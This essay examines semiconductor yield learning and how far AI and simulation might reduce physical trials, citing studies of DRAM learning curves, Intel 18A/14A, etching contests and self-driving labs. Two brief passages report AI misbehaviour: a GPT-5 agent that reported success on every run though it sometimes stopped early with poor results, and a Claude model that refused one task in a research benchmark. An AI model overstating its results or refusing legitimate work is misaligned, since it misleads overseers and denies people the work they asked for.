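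The formulas assume that one defect density applies to every product on a line, which isn't always true. In *Design-Manufacturing Interface*, Maly, Heineken and colleagues plotted the yields of eight products that one factory made in high volume over a year. The larger chips had higher yields, the opposite of what either formula predicts. Something about the designs must have affected yield more than area did. Designers may have packed the smaller chips more tightly, which would have made them harder to print.

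### Which defects a designer could predict

Random defects come mostly from particles that land on the wafer. Some come from the light that prints the circuit pattern, because it arrives as separate photons and a few spots get too little by chance. Systematic defects come from the design and the process. Two wires may be so close together that they merge wherever that layout appears, or a layer may come out slightly too thick.

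Engineers can test a machine without making any chips by passing blank wafers through it and counting the particles on them. From the count, they can estimate how many particles to expect, though not where each will land, and then clean or repair the machine.

Systematic defects are predictable in principle, since the same pattern under the same conditions fails every time. A designer with an accurate model could remove them before the factory makes the first wafer. In practice, they have often been the bigger problem. Appleyard and colleagues note that errors in which a step exceeds its physical tolerances are more serious in new processes, because engineers understand the settings less well. A Semiconductor Digest article from an earlier generation of chips reported that factories often understood their losses from particles much better than these "parametric" losses.

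Chips also weaken the argument that people need large production runs to find rare faults. Suppose a chip contains ten billion tiny holes that connect one layer to the next. For 90% of chips to have no bad holes, only about one hole in 100 billion can fail. But a single wafer with 600 of these chips has six trillion holes, so about 60 would fail at that rate. Engineers could estimate the failure rate from a handful of wafers, although finding the bad holes would take much more work.

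Large runs matter more for rare faults, such as those caused by a pump that wears out after 20,000 wafers. Engineers can look for some of these by running one machine continuously on blank wafers, but this test is less likely to reveal faults that depend on several worn machines at once.

### One learning cycle

Suppose a factory is developing a process with 30 layers, and many chips near the edge of the wafers don't work. A learning cycle might go like this:

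1. **Test structures.** Engineers have put simple patterns in the gaps between the chips, including pairs of interlocking metal combs that should never touch. A current between two combs on layer 10 reveals a short circuit.
2. **Inspection.** Machines scan the wafers after layer 10 and find few particles near the edge, so dirt is probably not the cause.
3. **Electrical test.** Probes check every finished chip. A map of the failures shows the same ring of dead chips on every wafer that went through one of the factory's four polishing machines.
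4. **Failure analysis.** An engineer cuts through a dead chip and looks at it under an electron microscope. A thin film of copper joins two wires, because the machine polished away too little metal near the edge.
5. **Process change.** The engineers increase the pressure at the edge and test the change on a split lot, a group of wafers in which some get the new setting and the others get the old one.

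If the combs no longer touch, the engineers can adopt the new setting, but they still have to check the first finished chips because harder polishing might make the wires too thin. Bohn and Lapré write that if results from the chips and the test structures differ, engineers have to revise their model of how the two are related.

An AI might take only seconds to connect the ring of dead chips with the polishing machine. It might also have avoided the problem, because a designer who knew that polishing is often uneven near a wafer's edge could have measured each machine on wafers with a plain copper coating and corrected the pressure before anyone made a chip. The designer would still have needed those wafers to learn how each machine polished.

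### Telling an improvement from chance

Step 5 is harder than it looks, because yields vary from wafer to wafer even when nobody changes anything. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used detailed yield data from five factories to simulate the same experiment in each. In four of the five, engineers would have had more than a 20% chance of overlooking a change that improved yield by 3%. The factories differed by a factor of four to ten, depending on the measure.

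A rough calculation shows that engineers need more wafers to detect an improvement when yields are noisier. Bohn and Lapré describe a split lot of 24 wafers, 14 made with the new method and 10 with the old. Suppose the new method raises yield by three percentage points, but yields typically vary by five points from wafer to wafer for other reasons. If the engineers accept a 5% risk of adopting a useless change, they will miss the real improvement almost 60% of the time. They would need about 96 wafers to reduce the chance of missing it to 10%. If yields varied by only 2.5 points, 24 would be enough.

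AI could reduce this noise. If it traced half the variation to small differences between two etching machines, it could adjust each wafer's result for the machine that processed it. It could also choose better changes to test, since detecting a ten-point improvement takes far fewer wafers than detecting a three-point one.

It also helps to measure earlier, as in a short-loop experiment, where engineers process wafers through only part of the sequence and then measure a test structure. Suppose each of 30 layers contributes equally and independently to the variation in finished chips. A measurement that isolated layer 10 would remove 29/30 of the variance, so engineers could detect an effect of the same size with a thirtieth as many wafers. This works only if they understand the cause well enough to know what to measure, and if the change doesn't cause trouble in a later layer.

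How well people learn can vary greatly. Bohn and Lapré had data from one chip company on how much it had to produce to raise a yield by ten percentage points. The amount ranged from under 10 units to more than 200 (the units are disguised to protect the company). The reasons included better systems for experiments and observation, knowledge from other products, and more resources for experiments at some times than at others. Some products may also have been easier to improve. Even so, a gap of more than twentyfold within one company is some of the best evidence that a more capable maker learns more from each unit.

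### Engineering effort and volume

Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the main type of computer memory, using quarterly data on 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. They estimated learning rates of 10% to 27% for successive generations of chips, averaging 20%. Japanese companies learned no faster than others, although many Americans at the time believed they did.

They also estimated how much companies learned from each other's output. A chip made by another company added about 0.3 times as much to a company's experience as one of its own, whether the other company was in the same country or abroad. For a company that had made a tenth of the world's output, total experience in units of its own production was therefore:

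1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7

Almost three-quarters of the company's experience came from chips that other companies had made. Taken literally, this means a newcomer with no output of its own would have 3 units of experience, and its costs would be only about 7% higher than this company's. Such a small gap is hard to believe for a company that had never made a chip, but the result does suggest that much production knowledge isn't tied to one factory. Some of it presumably spread through engineers, joint ventures and shared equipment suppliers.

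Knowledge carried over less well from one generation of memory chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant effect in only two of seven generations. This supports the view that each new process brings problems engineers have to learn about from scratch.

The learning rates are less certain. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition. They also couldn't separate the effects of learning from those of research that companies did after production began. They cite a 1992 study by Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM after accounting for current output and the passage of time. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies that made several products, and larger effects early in a chip's life.

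Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, studied what happened inside the factories and concluded that the learning curve came from deliberate work to improve yields and was not an incidental result of volume. Appleyard and colleagues, reporting an earlier version of this research, explain that factories could reduce defects faster by assigning more engineers to experiments and problem-solving. When a factory introduced a new process, its older ones improved more slowly because their engineers had moved to the new one.

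This suggests that factories were often short of engineers' time rather than wafers. Cheap AI would relieve that shortage, at least until a factory ran out of useful experiments to run on its wafers. But the engineers were still working with real wafers, so the finding doesn't show that they could have solved the problems without them.

Hatch and Mowery also found that some knowledge was lost when a company moved a process from where it was developed to the factory that would use it. Companies did better if they had a separate factory for development, put it close to the main one, and used identical equipment in both. A development factory is a form of learning before doing, since its engineers can remove many defects on a small number of wafers. But according to Appleyard and colleagues, the largest memory makers produced so many chips that their development factories could not match the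 conditions of full production, so some moved new processes out of them early.

Companies also start with poor yields because waiting costs more. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for making the same generation of memory chip, assuming a wafer cost $1,000 to process. If every chip had worked, each would have cost about $15. Poor initial yields added almost $14 per chip for one early producer and over $1,400 in an extreme case. Yet companies generally lost more by entering the market late, when prices had already fallen. A low yield at launch may therefore mean that managers chose to fix known problems later, so it doesn't measure how many problems they could have found in advance.

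### Yields on the newest processes

18A is Intel's most advanced process in volume production, which began in the second half of 2025. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, reported in November 2026 that yields had reached 70%. A Chinese news report based on the same story, 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%* (2026), says Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, described yields as very poor when he took over.

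Tan did not say whether the 70% referred to chips that pass basic tests, chips that also meet their performance targets, or chips that Intel can sell. The defect density implied by a 70% yield also depends on the size of the chip. By the Poisson formula, it is 0.36 defects per square centimetre for a 1 cm² chip and 0.045 for an 8 cm² chip.

This may explain an apparent conflict with a market rumour from July. TechNews' *AMD 也下單？傳英特爾 18A 良率升、贏多筆設計訂單* (2026) traced an 85% figure to a report by the investment bank KeyBanc. If the 70% figure is for a 1 cm² chip, a chip less than half that size would reach 85% at the same defect density. Or the rumour may have been wrong.

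Costs have also fallen by 40%, as Hsiao (2026) reported in October in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. A rise in yield from 42% to 70% would cut the cost of a working chip by that much on its own, but cheaper processing may have contributed. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) described a report that Intel had fixed the variation in yield between wafers. More consistent wafers add directly to output and make it easier to see whether the next change works.

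The record of 18A can't show how much production itself improved yields, because Intel's engineers were also working on the process while output grew. Intel's next process, 14A, is more informative because it isn't due to enter volume production until 2028. In August 2026, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said 14A's defects were falling faster than planned, and faster than on any Intel process since one from the early 2010s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. According to the article, Intel may have changed what it counts as a defect since then. Engineers are therefore removing many defects on development wafers, years before volume production. They may also be using what they learned from 18A, so 18A production could be contributing indirectly.

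Intel had a target curve for 14A's defect density, which shows that chipmakers can forecast roughly how fast they will learn. But predicting which defects they will find is much harder.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, usually publishes comparisons between its processes rather than their yields. In April 2025 it showed that N2, its first 2-nanometre process, had a lower defect density than its three previous major processes had at the same stage of development. Volume production began later that year. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, reports that N2's successor, A14, is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, reports that customers had sent TSMC four times as many finished designs for manufacture on the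 2-nanometre process as on the 3-nanometre process at the same point in its life. More designs give TSMC more chances to discover layouts that fail.

In the type of transistor used in N2, the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. Samsung began making chips with these transistors in 2022, about three years before TSMC. Yet press reports in late 2025 put the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process at only around 50% to 60%. These figures are unofficial, and the companies' chips differ. But the reports suggest that making a technology first doesn't guarantee a better yield, especially when a rival has more customers and more experience with the other manufacturing steps.

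### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is trying to reach the same level with no production history of its own. It licensed 2-nanometre technology from IBM, announced in July 2025 that it had made working transistors at its factory in Hokkaido, and aims to start mass production in 2027.

Most chip factories process wafers one at a time in many machines but heat or clean them in batches in others. Rapidus wants to process wafers one at a time at every step of making the circuits. The company says this will let it adjust a step after seeing the result on one wafer and collect more data for AI models.

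When a furnace heats 100 wafers at once, every wafer gets nearly the same treatment, so engineers learn a lot about one temperature and nothing about any other. If they heated the wafers separately, they could try 25 temperatures on four wafers each. Four wafers would give a noisy result for any one temperature, but all 100 together could show how yield changes across the range. The engineers would also notice a bad setting after spoiling a few wafers instead of a whole batch.

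Single-wafer machines have to work faster or in larger numbers to match a batch furnace's output, so this method may raise the cost of each wafer. It also can't help with steps that other factories already do one wafer at a time, including printing the circuit pattern. Rapidus is in effect betting that it can make up for a lack of cumulative production by learning more from each wafer. How well that works won't be clear until it has yields from mass production.

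### What simulation replaces and what still needs wafers

Chipmakers already use simulation for work that would be impossible by trial and error. The features they print are often smaller than the wavelength of the light, so the pattern on the wafer differs from the one on the mask, the plate that transmits or reflects light onto the wafer. Software calculates the difference and distorts the mask pattern to compensate. It also searches the whole design for shapes likely to merge or break. Without this software, engineers would have to print, measure and correct billions of shapes, using sets of masks that can cost more than $10 million each.

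Other programs calculate how atoms spread through heated silicon, how a transistor of a given shape will behave, and how a small error in one layer affects the shape of the next. Engineers can use them to reject most possible settings before processing any wafers. This work prevents many systematic defects, so those defects don't appear in any record of what the factory learned from production.

These programs need wafers too, but relatively few. To calibrate a printing model, engineers print a range of test patterns, measure thousands of widths, and adjust the model's constants until its results match the measurements. They can then apply the model to any number of new designs made with the same process. The measurements replace a much larger number of trials, as the protein structures used to train AlphaFold did.

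If a supplier changes the light-sensitive coating, however, engineers may have to print and measure the patterns again. Simulation is also weaker for etching, where a gas of charged particles reacts with the wafer and with material that earlier wafers left on the chamber walls. Engineers usually tune such steps through physical trials, and researchers have begun to measure how few trials an AI would need.

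Engineers can often use blank or partly processed wafers to learn how an individual machine behaves. They need complete wafers mainly to find the interactions between distant steps that the Samsung engineer described, and to confirm that finished chips work. They need long production runs to see how machines drift and wear in normal use.

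## How few physical trials AI systems need so far

Engineers still tune some chip-making steps, including etching, largely by trial and error. For a single step, they may test about a hundred recipes (combinations of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature) out of many trillions. Each test costs more than $1,000. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest held to see whether algorithms could find a good recipe more cheaply than engineers could.

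The players had to etch a deep, narrow hole of the right shape. They worked on a simulator, because real wafers would have cost too much and varied for unrelated reasons. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, plus another $1,000 per batch. The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress, which is some evidence that people who know more need fewer trials.

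The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far, then picks a next trial that looks promising or would reduce the model's uncertainty. The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching, and only 13 of their 300 attempts beat the expert. The researchers let one attempt keep running, and it cost $739,000.

The best results came when the expert began the search and an algorithm finished it, at a median cost of $52,000. By narrowing the range of settings, the expert raised the chance of a random recipe working from 0.003% to 0.27%. The algorithm had too little information if the expert handed over too early, but it was better at fine-tuning, so handing over too late wasted money.

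The number of trials probably fell by more than the cost did. Engineers submitted about four recipes per batch, which brought the cost to roughly $1,250 each, while the algorithms submitted one at a time, at $2,000 each. At those prices, the expert's $105,000 paid for about 84 recipes and the $52,000 for fewer than 42.

### Six times better than guessing

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of how many experiments this saves. The algorithms needed between 1.3 and 100 times fewer experiments than the methods they were compared with, with a median of six times fewer. But most of the studies compared the algorithm with choosing experiments at random, which competent engineers don't do.

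The etching contest shows how low a bar that can be. If a share s of all recipes would work, the number of random trials n that gives an even chance of finding one comes from:

(1 − s)ⁿ = 1/2

When s is 0.003%, n is about 23,000. An algorithm six times better than random would still need almost 4,000 recipes, compared with about 84 for the expert.

Fewer studies compare algorithms with people, and the differences they find are much smaller. In one study, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material, and a well-tuned algorithm took ten. In another, 50 chemists and an algorithm tried to improve the yield of a chemical reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. As in the etching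 contest, knowledge helped most at the start and systematic search helped most later.

One study in the review tested foresight more directly by comparing two algorithms in a search for a tough structure. Researchers gave one algorithm the results of computer simulations of how such structures deform, and gave the other no prior information. The informed algorithm needed a tenth as many physical tests. This large reduction came from a kind of simulation that engineers have used for decades, though mechanical structures are among the things they simulate best.

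Adesiji and colleagues also ran simulated searches and found that random variation in the measurements greatly increased the number of trials needed, especially when only a small range of settings worked well. The savings in trials may therefore be smaller in a factory, where results vary more than in a carefully run laboratory.

### A search on real equipment

*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on real machines at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. The aim was to grow better films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. The films were grown by sputtering, a cheap industrial method that knocks atoms off a block of material so that they land on a wafer. An algorithm chose the temperature, power and two gas flows. Two machines grew each film and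 measured its quality, though people still moved the wafers between them.

The algorithm found its best recipe on the 56th run, and the film had much less disorder than any sputtered gallium oxide film reported before. The researchers then found that the four settings acted largely independently, so a person could tune them mostly one at a time. The main exception was that the best oxygen flow depended partly on the temperature. A person following a simple rule based on these findings, without an algorithm, matched the earlier result after 65 runs and had clearly beaten it by the 85th.

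The algorithm thus saved only nine runs out of 65. It saved much more time, because the automated system could do seven or eight runs a day instead of three. It took about eight working days, compared with an estimated 22 for a person working without automation. The saving in runs would probably have been larger if the person had not been using a rule drawn from the algorithm's own data, but nobody measured how much larger.

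The best recipe the system found for growing films on sapphire also produced good crystals on gallium oxide wafers, with no further tuning. But even after 215 runs with only four settings to vary, a statistical model explained just 65% of the variation in runs that were not used to fit it.

### Language models as process engineers

The algorithms in the etching contest lost because they had no prior information about etching. Language models have been trained on the textbooks, so they might be able to do both the expert's part and the algorithm's.

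In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) tested AI agents on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Once a gas has covered the surface, longer exposure adds nothing, so the task is to find the shortest exposures that still give almost full growth. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 worked with a simulated reactor. It took an average of 5 to 18 experiments, depending on the process and the starting point, and reported success every time.

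The reports were sometimes too optimistic. When the agent started a slow process with exposures that were far too short, it used 18 experiments and chose settings that gave only 86% of full growth. When it started with longer exposures, it used eight experiments and reached 99%. A low count can therefore mean that an agent stopped too soon. The study did not measure how many experiments people would need on the same task. The reactor was simple. In most cases its behaviour depended on three unknown numbers, which someone who knew the formula could in principle have calculated from three exact measurements.

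*VPEvolve* (2026) applies a language model to the software that distorts chip masks so that patterns print correctly. Engineers control the corrections with a recipe, and often add special rules for patterns that print badly. Ordinary tuning methods can only adjust the numbers already in the recipe, but the language model could also write new rules. With ten runs of the commercial software per case, the language model's largest error in the position of a printed edge was smaller than that of any of seven other methods. All the runs were simulated, so the result shows that a model can make good use of a few software trials, but not how many wafers it would save.

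### Fewer experiments in AI research

The most careful comparison of AI systems with experts comes from AI research, not manufacturing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The AI system being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip.

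On seven tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was typically 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed 23 hours to reach a given result, the model would typically need about ten. It refused an eighth task. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

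If an AI had the same advantage in a factory with a learning rate of 20%, its costs would be slightly less than a quarter below human costs at the same output. A tenfold advantage would roughly halve them. There is no strong reason to expect the same advantage in a factory, since Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a computer could score in minutes with little random variation. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier Claude model fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

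The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. One of the best models, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. In a chip factory, where yields vary from wafer to wafer, it might adopt many useless changes.

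In another test relevant to whether thinking can replace trials, researchers made a model keep thinking between experiments instead of just waiting for results. It began to write down numerical predictions and to decide in advance when to abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

In the other, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them, using a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same project. Errors were measured on a scale where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation would leave even a perfect predictor with an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, and on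 the current trend they would close 90% of it around October 2030.

Factory results could be harder to predict than the results of these experiments, which involved no worn machines or damp plastic. Some could be easier, because engineers have much better theories of heat and stress than anyone has of how neural networks learn.

### Physical parts

Models have a weaker record with physical objects. In 2025 an engineer asked the leading models to plan how to machine a simple part, and they failed. They had trouble even identifying the part's features or judging whether it was symmetrical. A former production engineer at Toyota wrote in 2026 that little had changed since. Several generations of models have come out since the 2025 test, so it is poor evidence of what the best ones can do now.

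Training models in simulated workshops might not solve the problem. Machinists often complain about engineers who know the formulas and the design software but not what a real machine can do. An AI trained only in simulations might have the same weakness.

### Could AI research produce a better learner?

Today's models usually need far more examples than a person to learn a new skill. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI could remove this weakness without much contact with the physical world. AI research takes place inside data centres, so AI systems could become better than people at it while knowing little about factories. They could then design a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does, or fewer.

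The argument depends on such an algorithm also working outside the data centre. The algorithm behind AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, mastered both chess and Go, although a model trained on chess can't play Go. People can learn string theory with brains that evolved for hunting. Forethought concludes that learning methods transfer much more widely than the skills they produce.

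AlphaZero is a good example of breadth but not of learning from few trials, because it played millions of games against itself at almost no cost. The brain is a better example because it has breadth and learns from few trials. Human learning shows that an algorithm can be as efficient as a person, but not how much more efficient one could be. Forethought also acknowledges that it is unclear how much less training data language models need than they used to.

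An efficient learner would still need data from real workplaces. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months. This could work well for moulding lids, which thousands of people already do, but it would work less well for a new technology because there would be no workers to record.

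### What a trial records

Even the best learner can't extract information that a trial did not record. This matters less in mathematics, where a computer can often check an idea immediately and at almost no cost. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts this with biomedical research, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". Most factory trials have the same limitations.

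Suppose the lid factory records only whether each lid seals. If the yield is p, the average information from one lid, measured in bits, is at most:

H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Identifying one cause among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about ten bits of information. The table shows the smallest number of lids that could provide them.

| Yield | Most information per lid | Fewest lids needed |
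|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 11 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 35 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | about 120 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 bits | about 870 |

These limits apply equally to a superintelligence. As the yield improves, each lid provides less information, because almost every result is expected. The staff can partly get around this by choosing harsher conditions, so that about half the lids fail.

Better measurement helps more. A gauge that can distinguish 100 different amounts of warping provides up to 6.6 bits of information per lid. At a yield of 99%, a pass-or-fail test would need more than 80 lids to provide that much. A sensor that cost as much as a few thousand lids could be a good investment if it greatly reduced the number of lids needed in each learning cycle.

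Experimenters often discard information they already have. The algorithms in the etching contest received the measurements of each hole but not the picture of its shape, which the engineers could see. At NTT, the system measured how each film transmitted light across a range of colours but gave the algorithm only a single number. A model that can interpret pictures and whole spectra might learn more from the same runs.

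Other information never reaches a sensor. Machinists diagnose problems by feeling for steps as small as a thousandth of an inch, which a video would not show. Gloves with sensors might capture some of this information. In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025), a language model had to work out the rules of a simulated reactor using only sensors for pressure and changes in mass. Those sensors were enough, but the reactor's designers knew what the model would need to detect, whereas people building a new factory have to guess.

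Companies also lose knowledge they have recorded. The former Toyota engineer says plastic bumpers often came out a slightly different shade from the metal body, even with the same paint. At every launch, staff ran several rounds of trials to match the colours. The results were scattered across reports, spreadsheets, supplier emails and people's memories, so the next launch team had to rediscover many of them. An AI that could read all the files might recover a good deal of this knowledge, and having it keep proper records from then on would be cheap.

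Sensors can also help staff predict some faults. In the earlier example, the lids' rims stopped sealing after 100,000 lids because the mould had worn. If a precise gauge measured the mould after every 1,000 lids, the staff might see steady wear by the 5,000th and work out when the rims would stop sealing. Measuring wouldn't help with a part that snaps without warning, or with wear that speeds up suddenly.

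More sensors also produce more coincidental correlations. If a factory records 1,000 signals that have nothing to do with a fault, about 50 of them will appear related to it by chance at the usual 5% threshold. An AI that understood the process could dismiss most of these and test the rest. Some information, however, does not exist until the product is finished. If a chip fails only because of an interaction between steps 50 and 350, no sensor at step 50 can reveal the failure by itself, and someone may have to run a wafer through all the steps in between to find it.

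## Can the learning be done in parallel?

A wafer may need months to finish all its steps, but a factory can process thousands in the same time, and more if it adds machines. Learning cycles are harder to run in parallel, because staff often need the results of one round before they know what to try in the next. A superintelligence with plenty of money could buy more machines, but it would still have to wait for the results of one round whenever the next depended on them.

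### Rare faults need many units

If a fault strikes one unit in N, the chance that n units include no example of it is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, n has to be about:

n ≈ 3N

A fault that affects one lid in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 lids to find. One mould making 1,000 lids a day would take a month to produce that many, while 30 moulds would take a day, provided that the fault doesn't depend on how long a mould has been running.

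One example is often too few to explain a fault. If a fault affects one lid in 10,000, the staff would need to make about 157,000 lids for a 95% chance of seeing it at least ten times. After changing the process, they would need to make another 30,000 without the fault to be reasonably sure that it had become rarer than one in 10,000. Using more moulds at once would reduce the time both runs take.

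One batch can also reveal many faults. If there were 100 faults, each affecting one lid in 10,000, about 76,000 lids would give a 95% chance of seeing them all. That is only two and a half times the number needed for a single fault.

### Why one large batch is not enough

Some faults stay hidden until the staff have fixed others, as the hairline crack did behind the warp. Engineers can't tell whether a chip with a short circuit would also have been too slow. Fixes also cause new faults, such as wires that become too thin when engineers polish a wafer harder near its edge.

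Other faults take time to appear. If a part wears out after two years, running 1,000 machines for a day won't reveal the fault. Running 1,000 machines for a day does provide as much evidence as running one for 1,000 days if the part fails at random and at a constant rate.

A simple model shows how much the side effects of fixes matter. Suppose staff find and fix every fault present in each round, but each fix has some chance of creating one new fault. The table gives the number of rounds needed for at least a 50% chance that no faults remain.

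| Chance that a fix creates a new fault | Rounds, starting with 20 faults | Rounds, starting with 200 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 20% | 3 | 4 |
| 5% | 2 | 2 |

Having ten times as many faults adds at most four rounds, because the staff work on them all at once. How carefully they fix the faults matters more than their number. A designer who could foresee the side effects of a change would save rounds even without predicting any of the original faults.

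### How long the rounds take

If R is the number of rounds that have to follow one another, the total time is:

T = R × (build + detect + analyse)

Suppose a new product needs ten rounds. In each round, building and testing the units takes three months, and working out what to change takes half a month.

| | Rounds | Months per round | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineers | 10 | 3.5 | 35 |
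| Instant analysis | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Foresight that removes seven rounds | 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Instant analysis alone saves five months, while foresight alone saves more than two years. Foresight's advantage depends on physical work taking most of each round. If analysis took three months and building and testing took half a month, the work would take five months with instant analysis and 10.5 months with foresight that removed seven rounds. Software is often closer to this case.

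A better designer might have prevented 15 of the 22 surprises with the circuit-board machines. That would cut ten rounds to about three if rounds fell in proportion to surprises, but the number of rounds depends on the longest chain of faults that hide or cause one another, not on the total number of faults. If the staff would have found those 15 faults together in the first month, preventing them might save only one round.

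### Using more units to save rounds

A producer can sometimes avoid waiting for a result by preparing for every result it might get. Suppose a process involves ten choices with four options each, and the right option at one stage depends on the choices before it. Staff who settle one choice per round need ten rounds. If they try every combination of the first two choices at once, they need 16 variants but finish in five rounds. With m options per choice, settling k choices in one round takes:

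mᵏ variants

By testing 1,024 variants at a time, the staff could settle five choices per round and finish all ten in two rounds. Settling all ten in a single round would take more than a million variants, or only 1,024 if a designer could first rule out two of the four options at every stage. Foresight and parallel testing are therefore more useful together than separately.

The method works only for choices that someone has thought of, and variants can be expensive. Trying 1,024 temperatures needs no new tooling, but trying 1,024 lid shapes would need 1,024 moulds.

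Staff can test far fewer variants if the settings act mostly independently. Seven settings, each either high or low, have 128 combinations. In a standard designed experiment, staff make eight batches, with each setting high in four and low in the other four, arranged so that they can estimate each setting's effect separately. If they instead used the eight batches to change one setting at a time, they would be comparing single batches, with twice the random error. With equal numbers of batches under each condition, they would need 32 to match the designed experiment's precision.

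Running only eight batches risks misreading the results, because engineers can't distinguish the effect of one setting from the joint effect of two others. This hardly matters when settings act largely independently, as they did in NTT's process for gallium oxide films, but it could mislead engineers in a chip factory.

Engineers can also save rounds by making several fixes at once. If each of ten fixes has a 90% chance of doing no harm, the chance that all ten are harmless is only 35%, and when yield falls the staff won't know which fix caused it. If each fix has a 99% chance, the chance that all ten are harmless rises to 90%. Engineers who trust their judgement that much can bundle fixes, while others have to use time or extra units to separate the effects.

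### Making each round shorter

Chip factories can speed up an experiment by putting its wafers at the front of the queue at every machine. Bohn and Lapré report that these "hot" lots produce a result in roughly half the time of ordinary ones, but they delay other wafers. Even so, a result generally takes more than a month, so a factory may have about 50 experiments in progress at once.

Running many lots at once produces results often, but it doesn't let engineers build on them any sooner. Suppose a project starts seven lots a week and each takes seven weeks. It can start 364 lots in a year, but the engineers have to design each one before seeing the results of the previous 48. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, they can complete only seven in a year.

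Short-loop experiments, which use only part of the process, can shorten the wait much more. If a round that covers the whole process takes three months, one that covers a tenth of it might take about nine days. Nine short rounds and one full one would take 5.7 months, not counting analysis, compared with 30 months for ten full ones. But if half of the ten problems came from interactions between distant steps, the staff would need five full rounds and five short ones, which would take 16.5 months.

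Accelerated ageing tests deal with wear. Many kinds of chemical damage happen faster when a part is hot, and engineers often estimate how much faster with a formula based on the work of the chemist Svante Arrhenius:

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the temperature in normal use and T₂ is the temperature in the test, both measured from absolute zero. E is the energy needed to start the damaging reaction, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value for electronics, a test at 125°C ages a part about 78 times faster than normal use at 55°C. A thousand hours in the oven then represents almost nine years of use.

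If E is really 0.5 electronvolts, the same test represents only about two and a half years. Engineers can measure E by testing parts at several temperatures, but they have to know which reaction will cause the failure. Too much heat may also cause damage that would never happen in use, such as melting, and heating may not reveal faults caused by vibration or damp. An accelerated test can therefore replace years of waiting for a known kind of wear, but it's much less reliable for finding unknown kinds.

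### Experiments take machines away from production

Running more experiments per round also leaves fewer units to sell. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001) model this tradeoff mathematically in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*. A new product's price is often highest during ramp-up, so each lost unit is expensive. But early learning is worth more than late learning because it improves everything the factory makes afterwards.

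Suppose a factory starts 10,000 units a week with a yield of 50%, and uses a fifth of its capacity for experiments for ten weeks. It loses 10,000 working units. If yield then rises to 70%, the factory gains 2,000 working units a week and makes up the loss in five weeks. If the price has halved in the meantime, it needs ten weeks to recover the lost revenue. The experiments are an excellent investment if the product will sell for two years, but a poor one if it will be obsolete in three months.

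Terwiesch and Bohn also considered what happens when managers wrongly believe that learning comes from production volume alone. Such managers would run the factory at full speed and postpone experiments. This could also increase defects, since their model allows for faster production to cause more of them.

Bohn and Terwiesch's *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* shows, with examples from hard-disk manufacturing, that yield is especially valuable during a production ramp. When a factory can't meet demand, it loses a sale as well as the materials each time a unit fails. This raises both the value of a successful experiment and the cost of an unsuccessful one.

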